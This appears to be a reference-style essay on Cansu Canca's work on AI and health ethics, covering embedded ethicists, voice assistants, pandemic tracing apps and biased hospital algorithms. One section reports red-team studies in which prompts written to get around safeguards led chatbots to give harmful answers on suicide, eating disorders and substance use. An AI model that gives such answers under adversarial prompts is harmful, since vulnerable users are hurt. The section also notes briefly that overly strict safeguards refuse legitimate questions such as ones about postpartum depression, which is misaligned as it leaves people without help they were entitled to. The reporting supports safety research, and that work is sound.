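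Canca's writings also differ on when the ethicist gets involved. In the *Forbes* article, the ethicist is part of the team. In the 2020 article, developers use the Box first and call an expert when core principles conflict, which is closer to the hospital arrangement. McLennan and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a team that calls an ethicist only when it notices a problem will miss others. They want regular meetings with an ethicist, whether or not the ethicist is on staff.

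### Evidence on embedding

Ethicists have worked in research teams for long periods. McLennan and colleagues point to Jeantine Lunshof, who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering centre, attending lab meetings, helping to draft research protocols and co-writing papers. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* describes an ethics team that worked inside the Center for Neurotechnology for ten years. These examples show that scientists will accept ethicists on their teams, but not that doing so leads to better technology.

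Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024), in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, draw on seven health AI projects since 2019, ranging from skin diagnosis to robots for older people. They recommend nine methods they found useful, including observing developers at work, interviewing them, and looking for bias in the system. This is the most detailed account of an embedded ethicist's daily work, but the ethicists assessed their own methods and had no comparison projects without embedded ethicists. The evidence also comes from research consortia, and a company with a launch date may allow less time for these methods.

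Working so closely with a project also has a drawback. *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care* reviews the ethics of a cancer-care project with embedded ethicists. It supports their role in making trade-offs that general principles don't settle, but warns that an ethicist occupied with a project's daily difficulties may never raise more basic questions, such as how much influence large technology companies should have over health care. An IRB usually misses that question too.

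The broadest evidence about companies comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The review found that staff had become more aware of ethical issues, responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, and companies were using more toolkits and guidelines. But staff often lacked the training and organisational support to do the work well, and the tools rarely fitted the products they were working on.

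Those findings support Canca's emphasis on training and on help inside the project, and they give reason for caution about any general-purpose checklist, including the Box. They provide little evidence on whether embedding an ethicist works. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. AI Ethics Lab's description of the PiE Model gives no results from client projects. The case for embedding therefore rests on its plausibility and on practitioners' experience. Most of the proposals from Canca's critics have about as much support.

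### Who pays and who chooses

The client's money gives the client power over the advice. Canca told Context that most companies still treat ethics almost as part of communications and public relations, and that regulation and market perception drive their hiring and firing of ethics staff. If that is right, a company may want an ethicist mainly for appearances. McLennan and colleagues warn of this "ethics washing" and of the large differences in power between an ethicist and the people funding a medical AI product. They suggest that the team agree in advance on who decides and how to handle disagreements, and that the ethicist make the analysis as transparent as confidentiality allows.

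Those measures would leave a useful record of advice that the company rejected, but they would not make the company follow it. Canca's remark about incentives points to outside regulation as a stronger remedy than any in her method. If companies respond to regulation, it is part of what makes them listen to the ethicist on the team.

The other objection is that when the analysis leaves several permissible options, the company picks one according to its own priorities. In the guide by Canca and her co-authors, however, a company's principles direct the choice only after ethics experts have "laid out the ethically justified options", so a company may not simply rank profit above consent and present that as its philosophy. This answers the objection as long as the experts are free to rule options out. If the company also pays them, that freedom is in doubt, and this objection becomes the same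 as the earlier one.

Annoni describes a similar problem in medicine. A doctor who weighs the principles to decide whether to withhold information from a patient is both advocate and judge in her own case, and may sincerely believe she is impartial. Whole professions can also judge their own case when they define what the principles mean without asking the people affected. A company that weighs autonomy against harm reduction for its customers is in the same position as the doctor, and it also has a commercial interest in the outcome.

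Gert's procedure for hard cases, which Canca does not adopt, offers a partial check. Using it, we consider whether people would accept a kind of conduct if everyone knew it was allowed. Suppose the maker of the health coach ranks health above autonomy and lets the coach exploit a user's loneliness to get him to exercise. The company might defend that ranking in a meeting with its ethicist, but would find this harder if it had to state the ranking on the sign-up page.

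## What has Canca argued about AI in health care?

Canca began writing about AI and health in 2017, the year AI Ethics Lab became active. She wrote first about voice assistants, which were not designed for health uses.

### Voice assistants and the duty to help

A 2016 study in the medical journal *JAMA* found that assistants such as Apple's Siri responded inadequately to most statements like "I am depressed". In *Voice Assistants, Health, and Ethical Design*, Canca (2017) tested Siri, Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant on smoking and dating violence. She chose smoking because nobody disputes its harm and the habit usually starts in adolescence, and dating violence because many teenagers don't report it. Siri directed a user who talked about quitting to nearby tobacco shops, and suggested that a user who described abuse contact the abusive partner. Alexa recognised neither topic. Google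 Assistant did slightly better by running a web search. Canca used only a few prompts, so her test doesn't establish how often such failures happen.

In the second part of the essay, Canca asked whether the makers had done anything wrong. She rejected a strict duty to take every chance to improve users' health, because nobody could fulfil it and trying might make useful products fail. She looked for a weaker duty in three moral theories. A utilitarian engineer would decide case by case whether a health feature's benefits outweigh its drawbacks for the product. For a Kantian engineer, helping others is an "imperfect" duty, meaning that she must adopt it as a goal but has some freedom about when to act on it, whereas the duty not to deceive always applies. Under virtue ethics, an engineer should take her work's effects on people seriously and use good judgement. Canca concluded that all three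 theories support a "loose" obligation, and that an engineer deserves blame only if she completely disregards users' well-being.

Companies have a similarly loose obligation, but Canca held that a company acts wrongly if its incentives reward neglect of users' well-being and punish concern for it. She also suggested that the duty to make an improvement grows stronger once someone has pointed out an efficient way to make it, which leaves companies much less latitude. If an engineer could spend a day fixing an assistant that sends people who want to quit smoking to a tobacco shop, a utilitarian would say she has to do it.

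### From voice assistants to chatbots

Canca limited the loose obligation to "non-health-focused" technology, and general-purpose assistants no longer fit that description well. About a third of Americans now turn to AI with medical questions, according to a March 2026 survey cited in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *Will Medical AI Do More Harm Than Good?* Digital Watch's *Medical chatbots spark powerful debate over serious health risks and benefits* describes features OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced that answer medical questions using personal data, such as prescriptions and wearable-device readings.

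In 2025 Canca and Annika Marie Schoene, a research scientist on her team at Northeastern, found that safeguards against harmful answers about suicide and self-harm were easy to get around in four of the five chatbots they tested. They wrote to the companies behind the four and received only automated replies, according to Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* (2025). The researchers accepted that the same information exists elsewhere, but Canca argued that delay has value in itself, because suicide and self-harm can be impulsive and a chatbot answers very fast. She held both developers and the organisations that deploy chatbots responsible, and criticised them for telling people to use the tools at their own risk.

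In a 2026 follow-up, the pair tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions over hundreds of conversations. Most models' safeguards now worked well for suicide and self-harm but much worse for other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* gives a failure rate of 81 per cent for the newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek tested. Anthropic's Claude refused most often. Some models had stricter safeguards for insomnia or gambling than for eating disorders, which are far more dangerous. Because the pair wrote their prompts to get past the safeguards, the rates don't measure how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer.

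The two studies strengthen the case against the companies under Canca's 2017 argument. By improving their safeguards on suicide, the companies showed that they could fix such problems, and researchers have now told them where the remaining gaps are. The wrong is also more serious than it was with Siri, which mostly missed chances to help. A chatbot that gives someone with an eating disorder tips on suppressing appetite does harm, and companies have much less freedom over when to act on a duty not to harm than on a duty to help. Stricter safeguards have a downside too, because a chatbot that refuses every question about postpartum depression does not help a woman who wants to know whether she has it.

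### Prediction without explanation

In *Machine Learning as the Enemy of Science?*, Canca (2018) discussed the worry that opaque models make understanding look unnecessary if prediction is the main goal of science. Machine learning often predicts better than traditional science but does not explain its predictions.

Her counterexample is an algorithm that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. A doctor who knows only that a patient will probably return can do little except act "like an oracle". To prevent the return, the doctor needs to know its likely causes, which is what health science tries to find. Canca therefore treats an accurate prediction as a new observation, which scientists try to explain with testable hypotheses. She adds that such observations could correct human prejudice. A researcher who thinks of women as whiny might overlook signs that they are getting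 the wrong dose of a drug, but would find it harder to ignore a model that links dose, results and gender. She grants that algorithms can also amplify the biases of the people who build them.

The argument is right about science but overstates how helpless the doctor is. Acting does require causal knowledge, but knowing that a remedy works may be enough. For example, a hospital can phone its highest-risk patients two days after they go home. It needs evidence that the calls reduce readmissions, and a randomised trial can provide this without explaining why any of the patients would have come back.

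Broadbent and Grote, writing on epidemiology, agree with Canca that machine learning can help scientists make discoveries. They argue that it could uncover new concepts in public health if researchers don't impose causal requirements from the start. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, argues against the idea that machine learning works without theory. This challenges Canca's comparison with observation, because someone has to choose what a model predicts and from which data, and a bad choice can distort everything that follows.

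Language models can now propose explanations too, which blurs Canca's division of labour between the model that predicts and the scientist who proposes an explanation. A plausible explanation may be false, so her demand for testing still applies.

### Naming the infected

By 30 March 2020, Harvard and several other American universities were reporting Covid-19 cases without names and asking people to respect patients' anonymity even if they guessed who the patients were. In *Anonymity in the Time of a Pandemic*, Canca (2020) argued that members of a community had no obligation to respect that anonymity, and that infected people were not justified in asking for privacy.

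Weighing the harms, she argued that conventional contact tracing relied on a sick and frightened patient to remember two weeks of meetings, whereas people who knew the patient's name could work out for themselves that they had been exposed. She thought naming patients carried little risk because Covid-19 had no stigma; celebrities, politicians and Harvard's own president had announced their infections. She also argued that although privacy supports autonomy by giving people control over their own lives, concealing an infection deprives others of information they need for that control.

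The premise about stigma is the weakest part of Canca's argument. Canca set aside abuse of Asians and Italians as racism, not stigma against the infected, but a patient whom a university names suffers the abuse whatever we call it. The celebrities had also chosen to speak. South Korea is a better test, because its authorities traced people through phones, card purchases and security cameras and published warnings about patients' movements. Geoffrey Rockwell, a philosopher quoted in the University of Alberta's *COVID-19 contact tracing reveals ethical tradeoffs between public health and privacy* (2020), credits this tracing with helping to flatten the curve quickly. But the warnings, though they left out names, gave enough detail for strangers to identify some patients. Canca had considered and dismissed the danger that fear of exposure would deter people from getting tested, but when the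 press linked an outbreak in May 2020 to gay nightclubs in Seoul, that fear kept some visitors from getting tested until the city offered anonymous tests.

### A compulsory tracing app

Canca ended that essay by suggesting that technology might reconcile privacy and transparency. In April 2020 Canca, in *Why ‘Mandatory Privacy-Preserving Digital Contact Tracing’ is the Ethical Measure against COVID-19*, argued that governments should require everyone to use a tracing app. Her argument has five premises:

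1. Slowing the virus requires contact tracing, and manual tracing is slow and full of gaps.
2. Phones that record encounters can trace contacts faster and more accurately.
3. Good design can make abuse technologically impossible, which is safer than merely prohibiting it. Users learn only that they were exposed. The government gets a list of infected and suspected cases, but cannot see who infected whom or where anyone has been.
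4. A voluntary app leaves too many people out. In Singapore only about one person in six had downloaded the app.
5. A compulsory app intrudes less than measures that governments already use. Manual tracers learn where patients went and whom they met, and a lockdown in effect quarantines the whole population.

Canca concluded that mandating the app was the only ethical option, provided its code was public and ethicists and rights advocates audited it.

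A mandate removes the choice to refuse, so it seems to override autonomy. Canca replied that refusal also limits other people's autonomy, because those who meet a person without the app can't find out that they were exposed. But we don't usually owe strangers every fact that would help them decide what to do. They have a claim to this fact because the infection could hurt them, so the autonomy argument depends on the argument from harm.

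In her essay, Canca also allows governments to use the app to quarantine contacts as well as inform them. Someone whose phone picked up a neighbour's signal through a wall could be confined at home for two weeks and struggle to contest the order, because the app conceals who exposed them. Compared with lockdown, a compulsory app is the milder measure only if it lets the government lift the lockdown. Otherwise, it is an additional restriction.

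*Contact tracing apps: an ethical roadmap* takes the opposing side. It assumes, in Canca's favour, that an app is effective and secure, but still raises three objections: privacy in a wider sense than anonymity, the power of companies that monopolise data, and coercion. Buzzell (2020), in *Public Goods From Private Data*, finds a paradox in the debate, because the limits that protect privacy also undermine the justification for using an app.

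Buzzell's paradox is a problem for Canca's third premise. She wanted the government to have a list of suspected cases. Apple and Google built a system that notified exposed people but gave the authorities no such list, and many national apps adopted it. The system protected privacy better than her design, but officials could not use it to find contacts and quarantine them. It also required each user's consent, which ruled out the mandate.

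Other critics doubted that anyone could guarantee users' privacy. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *COVID Alert's Privacy Promises and Surveillance Risks* examined a Canadian app with one of the more protective designs, and found that full anonymity still could not be guaranteed and that employers might effectively require people to use the app. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, wanted legislation to stop institutions from requiring it. What happened with Singapore's app, which Canca had offered as an example of digital tracing, later supported her view that promises are not enough. The government had said it would use the data only for contact tracing, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it for criminal investigations.

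Canca also had support from *Effective Contact Tracing for COVID-19 Using Mobile Phones*, which defends compulsory use of India's Aarogya Setu app by comparing it with earlier public health measures that overrode individual choice. The paper relies on openness, limits on data collection and deadlines for deleting the data, the kind of rules Canca thought a government might break.

Later experience weakened Canca's fourth premise. About 28 per cent of the population of England and Wales used a voluntary contact-tracing app, and epidemiologists estimated that it prevented several hundred thousand cases by the end of 2020. A mandate might have prevented more, but the voluntary app's success suggests that calling a mandate "the only ethical option" was too strong.

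### Bias in a hospital algorithm

Interviewed for *In healthcare, ethical AI is a life-or-death issue* in Becker's Hospital Review, Canca used the example of a system that diagnoses skin cancer. For the product to be ethical, it must work on every skin colour in the society, which requires balanced training data. This matters most where doctors are scarce and the system becomes the main means of diagnosis. The development process must be ethical too, from collecting data to testing the system without endangering patients. Medicine already knows too little about women and minorities, she said, so a system trained on medical records will make more errors for them.

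In her October 2024 talk on precision health, Canca cited the best-known case of bias, which adding more patients to the data would not have fixed. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published it in *Science* in 2019. They studied an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs, and compared its risk scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for this help, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

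The algorithm used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm scored them as healthier. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the same figures to warn developers about proxies. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which removed most of the bias. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes the researchers' caution that they had studied one algorithm at one centre.

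The algorithm could predict costs accurately for both groups and still be unfair, because its designers had chosen the wrong thing to predict. Canca wants an ethicist to examine value-laden design decisions like this one before a product reaches patients.

### When staff must follow the algorithm

The other case in her talk concerned UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. According to the Institute for Experiential AI, Canca said that missing or incomplete data had led to faulty AI recommendations about care. Staff reviewed every recommendation, but physicians' advice was overridden, and the staff who chose between the physician and the AI faced penalties if they didn't follow the AI.

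In November 2023 the families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used it to cut off payment against doctors' advice and disciplined employees who departed from its estimates. They also allege that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate, based on how often denials were reversed on appeal. Few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so that rate can't be applied to all denials. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not decide coverage.

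In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead and dismissed the others, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true. A US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusing such care in advance rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, but that alone does not show that the tool caused the increase.

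Canca's point about incentives holds even if the families lose. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 17 days in a nursing home, and on day 17 she still can't climb the stairs to her flat. Most employees will end her stay, because anyone who extends it has to justify the decision and risks a bad appraisal, while ending it carries no risk for them. The company can then say that a human made every decision, and the algorithm will look accurate because staff are on record as agreeing with it. Canca had told Becker's that doctors need to be able to reason through a disagreement with a system, partly because their disagreements help to improve it. An insurer that penalises disagreement loses that information. It also punishes employees for their concern for the people they serve, which Canca said in 2017 no company may do.

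Removing the penalties would not be enough. In Obermeyer's study, doctors could decide whether to enrol many of the patients, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Because they saw patients one at a time, they could not see a bias that was visible only across thousands.

### Fairness in different settings

Canca also asked in the talk what fairness means in insurance, in acute care and in a pandemic, and said that answering this takes both social science and philosophy. Computer scientists define fairness in several ways. Demographic parity, for example, requires an algorithm to select the same proportion of each group, while equal opportunity requires it to find the same proportion of the people in each group who need help. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* says developers must apply these definitions with care in medicine because patients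 and the consequences of error differ between settings.

Suppose a clinic has two groups of 100 patients, with 20 seriously ill people in one and 10 in the other, and can treat 30. Under demographic parity, it would treat 15 from each group, so five ill people would go untreated while five healthy people were treated. Under equal opportunity, it could treat all 30 ill people. Equal opportunity is the better standard for acute care, such as detecting sepsis.

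In insurance, an algorithm can meet the same standard and still do harm. One that is equally good at spotting expensive patients of every race would also help an insurer turn sick people away, a danger that Canca raised with Becker's. In a pandemic, there may not be enough ventilators for everyone who needs one. Doctors could give them to the patients most likely to survive, which saves more lives but disadvantages people whom poverty has already made ill, or they could hold a lottery. With better data, doctors could estimate each patient's chances more accurately, but they would still have to choose between the two methods.
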